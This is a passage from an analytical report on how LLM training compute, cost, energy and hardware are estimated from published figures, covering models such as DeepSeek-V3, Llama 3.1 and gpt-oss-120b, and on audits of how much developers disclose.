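The hours support a narrower version of that argument. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek's model, but it uses 11 times as many parameters for each token (405 billion compared with 37 billion), and the two were trained on similar numbers of tokens. Relative to the number of active parameters, the two developers' chips processed text at about the same rate, so most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek matched Meta's rate with the help of FP8, so the comparison doesn't show that the H800's slower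 links had no effect on its speed.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and quotes the company's chief executive as saying that its problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. That remark suggests the bans had an effect, even if they didn't stop DeepSeek from training V3.

The evidence about DeepSeek-V4 is much weaker. According to Ríos and colleagues, press reports suggest that DeepSeek trained it on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports. Their references include a Tom's Hardware story that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware, and a Reuters story about a model "tailored for Huawei chips". DeepSeek may not have done what the authorities urged, and a developer can tailor a model to run on a chip without training it there.

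Ríos and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek serves V4 to users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, but those reports don't cover training. DeepSeek's own report on V4 refers to "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, and elsewhere uses "NPUs" for Huawei's chips. This slightly suggests that post-training did not run on Huawei's chips, but it is too little to establish which chips the company used, especially for pretraining.

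Policymakers would draw different conclusions depending on which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. If it used only NVIDIA chips, China's leading open developer still depended on American technology, and officials would want to know how it got the chips. If it used mostly Huawei chips, further restrictions on NVIDIA would have less effect. If it used both, policymakers would need the share of training hours on each to judge how much DeepSeek depended on NVIDIA.

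The same gap makes it hard to map the industry's dependence on particular suppliers. Among notable developers, the audit found Ascend chips only in Zhipu's training documentation. Alibaba reportedly uses its own chips alongside NVIDIA's. A developer that had obtained restricted chips illegally would have a reason not to name them, so the models with missing hardware information probably differ from the rest.

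### Cost

The usual way to estimate training cost is to multiply accelerator-hours by a rental price. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours by an assumed $2 an hour to get its widely quoted $5.576 million, which is roughly what renting the chips for the final run would have cost. The figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and data, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying and running its own cluster.

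Other writers often drop these conditions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 "significantly more cost-efficient". It doesn't say whether the GPT-4 estimates cover the same kinds of spending, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing the models' costs.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, records two more mistakes. One report gave the training time as "2,788M" GPU-hours, a thousand times too high. An automated checker caught that error but wrongly claimed that the $5.6 million figure was a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper, when it is in a table near the beginning.

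The estimated cost of training also depends heavily on the assumed price per GPU-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. But it puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Hours | Price per hour | Estimated cost |
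|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $2 | $5.576 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $2 (assumed here) | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.38 million | $2 | $2.75 million |
| EngGPT2 | About 250,000 | €2 | €500,000 |
| Puro-2B | About 22,500 | Under $0.23 (implied) | Under $5,090 |

The prices are similar, but the chips differ. EngGPT2's €2 price was mostly for A100 time, while Olmo's $2 was for the faster H100. Puro-2B's developers used RTX 5090s, which NVIDIA sells mainly for gaming. Of the figures here, only Olmo's, from Ettinger and colleagues, is based on elapsed time, so it includes evaluation and lost days that DeepSeek's may not.

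### Energy and carbon

Multiplying the training hours by the power each chip draws, then adding the electricity used by the rest of the data centre, gives an estimate of training energy. An H800 has a rated power of about 700 watts, so the chips in DeepSeek-V3's final run would have used up to about 2 gigawatt-hours. Data centres typically use 1.2 to 1.7 times as much electricity as their computers, because of cooling and other overheads. That raises the estimate to between 2.3 and 3.3 gigawatt-hours, not counting the machines' other components.

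Energy estimates based only on accelerator hours can be too low. Noor's early research used 16,800 A100-hours, or 6.7 megawatt-hours at the chips' rated 400 watts. The published figure is 10.7 megawatt-hours, about 60% higher, because it also covers conventional processors and overheads.

The energy estimate also depends on which count of hours is used. The developers of Apertus 1 estimated about 5 gigawatt-hours for pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming 560 watts for each module. That figure matches the realistic 90-day run. At the same wattage, the 6 million hours they give for the main run would come to only 3.4 gigawatt-hours.

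A carbon estimate also needs the location, because electricity is much cleaner in some places than in others. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which trained Apertus, uses hydropower and is almost carbon neutral. Meta's published emissions for the Llama 3.1 family imply about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour, if its H100s ran at their rated 700 watts. DeepSeek's description of its cluster gives no location, so V3's emissions could range from very low to well over a thousand tonnes.

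Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated emissions for 5,227 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads each. Hugging Face has had a field for emissions since 2022, but less than 0.2% of repositories use it, so the researchers sorted the models into three tiers by how much information was available. The first tier has enough published information for several independent checks. For the second, the researchers filled gaps using patterns from the first. The third has little or no published information, so its estimates rest on rough assumptions.

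If a developer doesn't disclose emissions or energy, the method starts from the amount of computation:

emissions = (FLOP × extra time ÷ chip speed) × chip power × data-centre overhead × carbon per unit of electricity

"Extra time" allows for restarts and debugging. The number of chips cancels out because twice as many chips would, in principle, finish in half the time. Utilization also cancels out because the method assumes that a chip running at half its top speed uses half its rated power.

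That assumption is doubtful. Apertus's developers report that the chips ran at about a third of their advertised speed, but the energy estimate assumes they drew 560 watts, 85% of the 660-watt limit. Slow chips can use nearly as much power as fast ones while taking longer to finish. Unless the allowance for extra time makes up the difference, the formula will give too low a figure for inefficient runs.

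Wang and colleagues estimate the total at about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. They call this a conservative lower bound for public open models because it leaves out less popular ones. Meta's 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.1 would be about a fifth of the central estimate, so the total depends heavily on a few very large models. If the documentation for one of those omits the chip or location, that could matter more than similar gaps for thousands of small models.

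## Estimating training compute from published figures

Developers rarely publish a model's total training FLOP, but outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the model's active parameters by its training tokens, or from the number of chips used and the hours they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies them to recent models.

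### Parameters and tokens

The architecture-based method uses a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of three calculations, each of which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The first is the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP. The other two calculations make up the backward pass, which determines how to adjust the model. One traces the error back through the layers, and the other works out how much each parameter contributed to it.

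Running a finished model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Erben and colleagues use these figures to estimate the compute for one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's version of Llama 3.1. That stage trains one copy of the model and runs a frozen copy for comparison, so it takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the stage needs about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original training.

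The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Longer texts require more comparisons per token, and the extra work per token is roughly 6 × layers × model width × text length, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the formula's result for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072. Only about 5% of the training used the longer texts, so the whole run needed about 7% more compute than the formula gives. Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP is also about 7% above the formula's 3.8×10²⁵.

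Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them later, which raises the factor of 6 to about 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a formula for training time that uses 8, from the developers of the training software Megatron-LM. Meta avoided this recalculation for Llama 3.1's 8,192-token texts.

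### Chips and hours

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

If the developer publishes accelerator-hours, multiplying them by 3,600 gives the product of the first two terms, the number of accelerators and the training time in seconds. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit BF16 and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit FP8.

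Utilization is usually the missing number. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Some papers report it for their own training runs, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates Llama 1's utilization from Meta's reported speed of 380 tokens per second per chip.

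| Training run | Chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% |
| Llama 1 65B | A100 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 38–43% |
| EngGPT2, pretraining | A100 | 21% |
| EngGPT2, long documents | A100 | 14% |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | A100 | 8% |

*Deep Ignorance* also cites a practical ceiling for the H100 of 794.5 trillion FLOP per second, about 80% of its advertised speed. A per-GPU speed above that ceiling would be suspicious for a full training run on H100s.

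The figures in *EngGPT2* come from its developers' own assessment of the model under the EU's rules. Multiplying each stage's hours by its speed gives a total of about 5.7×10²² FLOP. The stages after pretraining took 7% of the hours but contributed only 3% of the computation, because the chips ran much less efficiently than in pretraining.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 have enough published figures for both methods. Llama's chip-hours are from Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives hours for each stage, and the table uses only the pretraining hours to match the token total. DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same peak speed as the H100.

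| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.29×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Computation at full BF16 speed | 1.10×10²⁶ FLOP | 9.48×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Utilization at which the methods agree | 34.5% | 34.6% |

Both results are plausible. Llama's implied utilization is a little below the 38% to 43% that Meta reports, but most of the difference comes from attention. Erben and colleagues' more detailed count raises the figure to 37%. Meta's hours may also include post-training or time when the chips were idle. Hardware failures probably explain little of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered utilization by only about 1%.

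Meta's own figure of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP matches the architecture-based estimate almost exactly. This is weak confirmation, because Meta may have used the same formula.

DeepSeek's implied utilization depends on which number format is used to set the chip's peak speed. Against the peak for FP8, the format the company mostly used, it is only 17%. That is below the typical range but still believable, because some of the calculations ran in slower formats and a chip that calculates twice as fast spends more of its time waiting for data.

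Estimating compute from DeepSeek's GPU-hours alone is harder because the result depends on which peak throughput is used. Assuming 40% utilization, the estimate is 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP with the BF16 peak and 7.6×10²⁴ FLOP with the FP8 peak. The architecture-based method avoids this problem because it counts an operation as one FLOP in either format.

### What a consistency check can detect

Solving for utilization is a quick way to catch large mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* records a thousandfold error in DeepSeek-V3's GPU hours, and the erroneous figure implies a utilization of 0.03%. Using all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would also be an obvious mistake, because it would imply that the chips ran at more than six times their BF16 peak.

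Smaller mistakes can pass a utilization check. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16.55 trillion tokens in 39.3 million GPU-hours. Both numbers appear in Meta's documents, but the token figure is a prediction of the best amount of data for Meta's computing budget, not the amount used, and the hours cover all three model sizes. Together they imply a utilization of 29%, well within Erben and colleagues' typical range.

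A utilization range of 20% to 60% is wide enough to fit almost any reasonable token total. With Llama's actual hours, it would allow anything from 9 to 27 trillion tokens. Using the developer's own utilization figure narrows the estimate but can bias it upward, because the simple formula ignores attention and some of the hours may have gone to other work. Meta's 38% to 43% would give 17 to 19 trillion tokens.

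The check also can't detect an error that changes tokens and hours by the same factor. If DeepSeek had really processed twice as many tokens in twice as many hours, the implied utilization would still be 34.6%. The agreement therefore doesn't settle the doubts that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions about DeepSeek's figures.

DeepSeek's figures for training tokens and GPU-hours may not be independent. DeepSeek reports needing 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million, the published number of pretraining hours. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from a rounded rate instead of adding up logged hours. If so, an error in the token count would also affect the hours, and comparing the two figures would not reveal it.

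Testing the scale of a run would require evidence from outside the developer's documents. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers could help verify a rough hardware-based estimate.

### Working backwards from gpt-oss-120b's hours

For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours and 5.13 billion active parameters, but gives the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens". At 40% utilization in BF16, the chips would have performed 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by 6 × the active parameters gives about 97 trillion tokens. Different assumptions about utilization or precision would give very different totals.

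| Assumption | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| BF16, 40% utilization | 97 trillion |
| FP8, 40% utilization | 194 trillion |
| BF16, 20% utilization | 49 trillion |
| BF16, 40% utilization, half the hours for post-training | 49 trillion |
| BF16, 20% utilization, half the hours for post-training | 24 trillion |
| BF16, chips 40% busy, with some work repeated to save memory | 73 trillion |

OpenAI doesn't name the number format it used for pretraining. Its model card mentions a 4-bit format, MXFP4, but only for storing most of the weights during post-training.

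It is also unclear how many of the 2.1 million hours, if any, went to post-training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, with a method similar to o3's. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which they often do less efficiently than processing existing text.

Attention accounts for a larger share of compute here than for Llama 3.1 because the model has so few active parameters. Half of its 36 layers compare each token with all the preceding text. If the training texts were 8,192 tokens long, this would add about 12% to the formula's compute estimate and lower the token estimates accordingly. At 131,072 tokens, attention would take nearly twice as much compute as the formula counts.

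A total of 97 trillion tokens would be exceptionally large, at about three times DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 32 trillion. It would also mean about 19,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 2,462 for V4-Flash. A smaller total is also possible. Training gpt-oss-120b on 32 trillion tokens in 2.1 million hours would imply 13% BF16 utilization, which is low but close to what EngGPT2's developers report for long-document training. The published hours give reason to suspect that OpenAI used an unusually large amount of data, but they can't establish how much.

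### A stage-by-stage account

A developer has a much easier task, because it knows how long each stage ran and on how many chips. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute for a family of models that Thomson Reuters built by training Alibaba's Qwen models further. The paper follows the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines, applying the formula to each group of chips and adding up the results. The table shows the larger model, which was trained on NVIDIA B200s with an assumed BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second.

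| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50×10²³ |
| Preference optimization, two rounds | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4×10²¹ |
| First reinforcement learning stage | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76×10²² |
| Judging answers in that stage | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8×10²¹ |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40×10²³ |
| Judging answers in that stage | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00×10²² |
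| Total | | | | 4.60×10²³ |

The account includes computation that someone working from a token count could easily miss. During reinforcement learning, separate chips ran language models that scored Thomson's answers. Reinforcement learning, including this scoring, took 44% of the computation.

The utilization column is the weakest part. Chen and colleagues measured utilization while training the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The measurements varied widely during reinforcement learning, at 35% ± 16.5 percentage points in the first stage and 56.3% ± 19.3 points in the second. The researchers also assumed that the judging chips had the same utilization as the training chips, although the two did different kinds of work.

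The 85% figure for continued pretraining is well above the typical range and even above the 80% practical ceiling that *Deep Ignorance* cites for the H100, though the B200 is a newer chip. This may be because the software measured how much of the time the chips were busy, which can be much higher than the share of peak arithmetic they achieved. If the true figure were 40%, this stage would fall to 1.2×10²³ FLOP and the total to about 3.3×10²³. Chen and colleagues note that assuming 30% for every stage would cut their total by more than half.

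The architecture-based formula could test this. The base model, Qwen3.5-397B, has 17 billion active parameters, so 2.50×10²³ FLOP would correspond to about 2.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. A much smaller actual token count would mean 85% was too high. Chen and colleagues give the formula as an independent cross-check but report no result from it.

The total also covers only the training that Thomson Reuters added. If Alibaba trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did with Qwen3, that training would have taken about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the Thomson Reuters total. Whether a company that modifies a model must count the original training is a legal question.

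### Comparing models by estimated compute

Researchers often use the architecture-based formula to compare how efficiently models learn. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* applies it to 15 models. The company bases its claim of a 4- to 10-fold reduction in training computation on the results.

One entry in its table is "Llama-3.2-8B", with 15 trillion tokens and 7.2×10²³ FLOP. No such model exists, as Meta (2024) announced Llama 3.2 only in sizes of 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters. DatologyAI's tables of test results list Llama 3.1 8B instead, and that model's token total is about 15 trillion, so the mistake is almost certainly in the name, and correcting it doesn't change the estimate.

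DatologyAI says SmolLM3-3B and Granite-4.0-3B had "an order of magnitude more compute" than its own 8-billion-parameter model, but its table lists 4 and 5.6 times as much. The tenfold figure fits a different comparison in the paper, between DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model and Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B.

The formula also works poorly for the two Llama 3.2 models that do belong in the table. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by pruning and then distillation, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets. Multiplying 6 by the small model's parameters and tokens leaves out the compute used to run the larger models and to train the model that Meta pruned.

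The published hours suggest that this missing work was substantial. The parameter counts below are from Replicate's copy of the model card. The hours are from NVIDIA's copy, with those for the 1B model calculated from the total.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 3.21 billion |
| Training tokens | up to 9 trillion | up to 9 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.6×10²² FLOP | 1.7×10²³ FLOP |
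| GPU-hours | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| Implied utilization | 5% | 11% |

Utilization this low could mean that the hours include running the larger models, but those models can't have processed all 9 trillion tokens in that time. Running both on every token would take 2 × 78 billion × 9 trillion, or 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP. The chips would have needed 96% utilization for the 3B model and 112% for the 1B. Meta may have used the larger models for only part of the training, saved their outputs for reuse, or left some of the larger models' computation out of the hours.

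Counting the larger models' computation would raise Llama 3.2's total and make DatologyAI's models look more efficient by comparison. But the formula also leaves out the computation DatologyAI used to generate synthetic data. The company generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its 20-trillion-token dataset, so about 0.4 trillion of the 1 trillion tokens used to train each model were synthetic.

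If an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic training text, generating it would have taken at least 6.4×10²¹ FLOP, more than a third of the 1.8×10²² FLOP used to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Including this compute would reduce the model's advantage over LFM-2.5-1.2B from about 11-fold to 8-fold, and a 30-billion-parameter generator would reduce it to about 4.5-fold. These generator sizes are illustrative, and a company can divide the compute used to generate synthetic data among all the models trained on that data.

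### Epoch AI's estimates and their uncertainty

Many of the compute figures that researchers quote come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*. It uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from parameters and tokens, because the hardware-based method usually requires a guess about utilization, according to *Estimation*, a guide to the database.

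Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. A developer knows its own utilization, and the method captures unusual training techniques without requiring the developer to reveal the model's design. The two recommendations are compatible because outsiders and developers have different information.

When Epoch AI has to estimate compute from chips and hours, it typically assumes a utilization of 30% to 50% or takes a figure from similar models. For the image generator ImageGPT, it multiplied 2,500 days on NVIDIA's V100 chip by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and an assumed utilization of 30%, which gave 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that only 22 models in one analysis of training trends had utilization estimates.

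Epoch AI often has to infer the number format too. It uses details in the paper or code if it can find them, and otherwise picks the most likely format. A language model helps classify the formats, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models. Mistaking FP8 for BF16 would halve a hardware-based estimate.

Each entry has a confidence level, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The last column applies that interval to an estimate of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

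| Confidence level | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | 1.1×10²⁴ to 9.9×10²⁴ |
| Likely | 10 times | 3.3×10²³ to 3.3×10²⁵ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 1.1×10²³ to 1.0×10²⁶ |

The "Confident" level covers both figures that developers report directly and estimates in which only the utilization is a guess. The reported figures are usually off by much less than a factor of three. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. But the confidence level alone doesn't justify ranking two models whose estimates differ by less than a factor of three.

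Epoch AI can also estimate compute when a developer discloses almost nothing. It plots test scores against training compute for models with known figures, fits a curve for each test, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. It advises leaving these estimates out of any study of whether compute predicts test scores, because the estimates already assume that it does. The method could overestimate the compute for a small distilled model, which may score well because of what it learned from a larger one.

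## How much developers disclose, and how it changes between releases

Four research teams have measured how much developers disclose about their models. Three checked documentation against a fixed list of criteria, and the fourth looked at which models people download. Developers usually state the size of their training data, less often give the type and number of chips, and almost never publish a full language breakdown. There is evidence that disclosure is declining, but part of the apparent decline comes from changes in what the researchers measured.

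### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, mostly about their flagship models. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computation and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

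The mean score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Companies did especially badly on training data and compute. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could rebuild it. Companies met an average of 15% of these, and eight of the 13 met none. Companies met an average of 26% of the nine compute indicators. Nine companies named their compute provider, but only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run used.

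Five of the companies had open-weight flagship models.

| Company and model | Total score | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 26 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 9 |

Wan and colleagues divide these developers into two transparent ones, IBM and AI21 Labs, with an average score of 81, and three opaque ones, with an average of 30. This division doesn't hold for training figures, since AI21 Labs has twice DeepSeek's total score but scored lower on both data properties and compute. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed a dataset size of 1.2 trillion tokens and training compute of 6.00×10²³ FLOP, but in 2025 it disclosed neither figure.

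The drop in the mean from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. The average for the nine companies assessed in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points. Most of the remaining difference comes from a change in the companies assessed, since the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16.

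The questions changed too. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024 and that the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. Developers' specific answers are therefore better evidence of a decline than their total scores. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 A100s, but for Llama 4 it gave 7.38 million H100-hours and no chip count. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and did not name one in 2025.

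### 41 releases and 24 criteria

Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases from 17 model families on the same 24 indicators, all taken from the 2025 index, to avoid the problem of changing questions. They looked only at pretraining and stopped searching for new releases on 29 August 2026. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every score. The second reviewer worked from the first reviewer's records, so we don't know how often they would have agreed if they had worked independently.

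The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 27 open-weight releases scored between 1 and 10, and the 14 fully open ones between 14 and 18. The table shows the criteria most relevant to training figures. The last two columns show how often a release met a criterion its predecessor had missed, and how often it missed one its predecessor had met.

| Criterion | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) | All (of 41) | Gained | Lost |
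|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | 23 | 14 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Language mix | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Subject mix | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Compute provider | 6 | 11 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Training time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Computation in the final run | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Developers disclose data size more consistently than the other figures, and only one release, Gemma 3, lost credit for it. Only Llama 2 and the first Falcon models, both from 2023, met the language criterion. The criterion for final-run computation was met only by OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, both fully open. The hardware criterion is stricter than the Hugging Face audit because it requires the number and type of chips, while the audit looked only for signs of who made them.

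Ten of the families had more than one release in the sample, which gave 24 pairs of successive releases. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all pairs, releases lost credit 38 times and gained it 28 times.

This is fairly weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about a third of the time. Families with many releases also count for more, and DeepSeek accounts for three of the falls. Comparing only the first and last release in each family also gives more falls than rises (six falls, two rises and two ties), but ten families is a small sample.

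### DeepSeek, Llama and OLMo

The changes within a family are often more informative than its total score.

| Release | Score | Gained credit for | Lost credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V2 | 6 each | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | Chips | Data processing methods and their purpose |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | | Chips |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | | Which models it derives from |
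| Llama 1 | 10 | | |
| Llama 2 | 6 | Language mix, compute provider, use of customer data | How Meta acquired the data, public datasets, data processing (three criteria), training time, chips |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | Data processing (three criteria), chips | Language mix, use of customer data |
| OLMo 1 | 15 | | |
| OLMo 2 | 17 | Final-run computation, which models it derives from | |
| OLMo 3 | 17 | Web crawling, subject mix, chips | Final-run computation, compute provider, which models it derives from |

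DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets credit only for disclosing its data size and its training stages and objectives. Outsiders can still estimate its training compute from its parameter and token counts, but unlike with V3, they can't check the estimate against chip-hours.

Meta published a list of data sources for Llama 1, a language table instead for Llama 2, and neither for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score still rose because Meta described its data processing in detail. That description helps a researcher who wants to copy Meta's filters, but it doesn't help an author find out whether a book was in the training data, or a Thai speaker find out whether Thai was.

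The sample omits Llama 4, gpt-oss, Kimi and GLM. Llama 4 has no technical report, and Islam and Zaman usually required one. That requirement probably makes disclosure look better than it is across all open models, because it favours developers who write long reports.

OLMo 3 has the same score as OLMo 2, but the two differ on six criteria. OLMo 3 lost credit for final-run computation, but this matters less for estimating compute because the Allen Institute for AI gave the number of chips and the days they ran.

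Two of the study's rules make lower scores for later releases more likely. Earlier documentation counts for a later release only if the developer says that it still applies, so a developer that changed nothing but didn't say so would lose credit. Islam and Zaman also scored the documents available in 2026, which gave developers of older models more time to add to theirs. The researchers don't claim that anyone withdrew information. They recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed.

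### How strict criteria affect the results

Meta's technical report gives Llama 3.1's pretraining computation as 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, but the model doesn't meet the criterion because Islam and Zaman found no explanation of how Meta measured or estimated the figure. Only two of the 41 releases meet the criterion, though others may still have a usable compute figure. Since 37 state their data size and anyone can count the parameters in downloaded weights, outsiders could make at least a rough estimate of compute for most of the sample.

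The language criterion is also strict. All 14 fully open releases fail it, although outsiders could count the languages in their data. BLOOM fails despite publishing a table of bytes per language, perhaps because the criterion requires the share of documents in each language.

For an open-weight model, missing language information is a much bigger problem, because there is no released dataset to count and the weights don't show how much text was in each language. Strict scoring therefore exaggerates the gaps in compute information more than the gaps in language information.

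Yes-or-no scores also depend on how the researchers read the documents. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek credit for the training time, chips and compute provider of R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Islam and Zaman gave V3 credit only for its chips, although its report states the GPU-hours and calendar time for pretraining. Their focus on pretraining may explain some of the difference. They also gave Apertus no credit for hardware, even though its developers disclosed the type and number of chips.

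A few decisions like these could easily change the trend, because five of the 11 falls, including all three of DeepSeek's, were by a single point. The finding that language breakdowns are rare would hardly change.

The gap between fully open and open-weight models also comes partly from the scoring. Four criteria cover customer and licensed data, and a developer can get credit by stating that it used none. Fully open releases met nearly all of these criteria, while open-weight releases met almost none. Another two cover training code and enough information to rebuild the data, which come close to defining a fully open model. These six criteria account for just over half of the 11-point gap between the groups' averages.

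### A test with partial credit

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, used a more forgiving method, giving one point for partial information and two for clear information. They scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 criteria, most of which come from the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. They work at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, and their benchmark is meant to help public bodies choose language models.

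The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Scores ranged from 18 for Nous Hermes 2, a Mistral model modified by another company, to 38 for Apertus 70B. The average is much higher than in the other two audits, but this audit's criteria include easier items such as the release date and type of architecture.

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 93.6% |
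| Distribution and access | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 48.4% |
| Compute and energy | 11.5% |

Strict yes-or-no scoring isn't the only reason developers score poorly on compute and energy. Even with partial credit available, 33 of the 39 models received no credit for training energy. But two of the three criteria in this area concern energy, so the low score is weaker evidence of whether developers publish chip-hours or FLOP.

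No separate criterion covers the number of training tokens or the language mix, which helps explain how gpt-oss-120b tied for third place with 31 points without disclosing an exact token total. Apertus ranks first here but has one of the lowest scores among the fully open releases that Islam and Zaman assessed, so a model's rank depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

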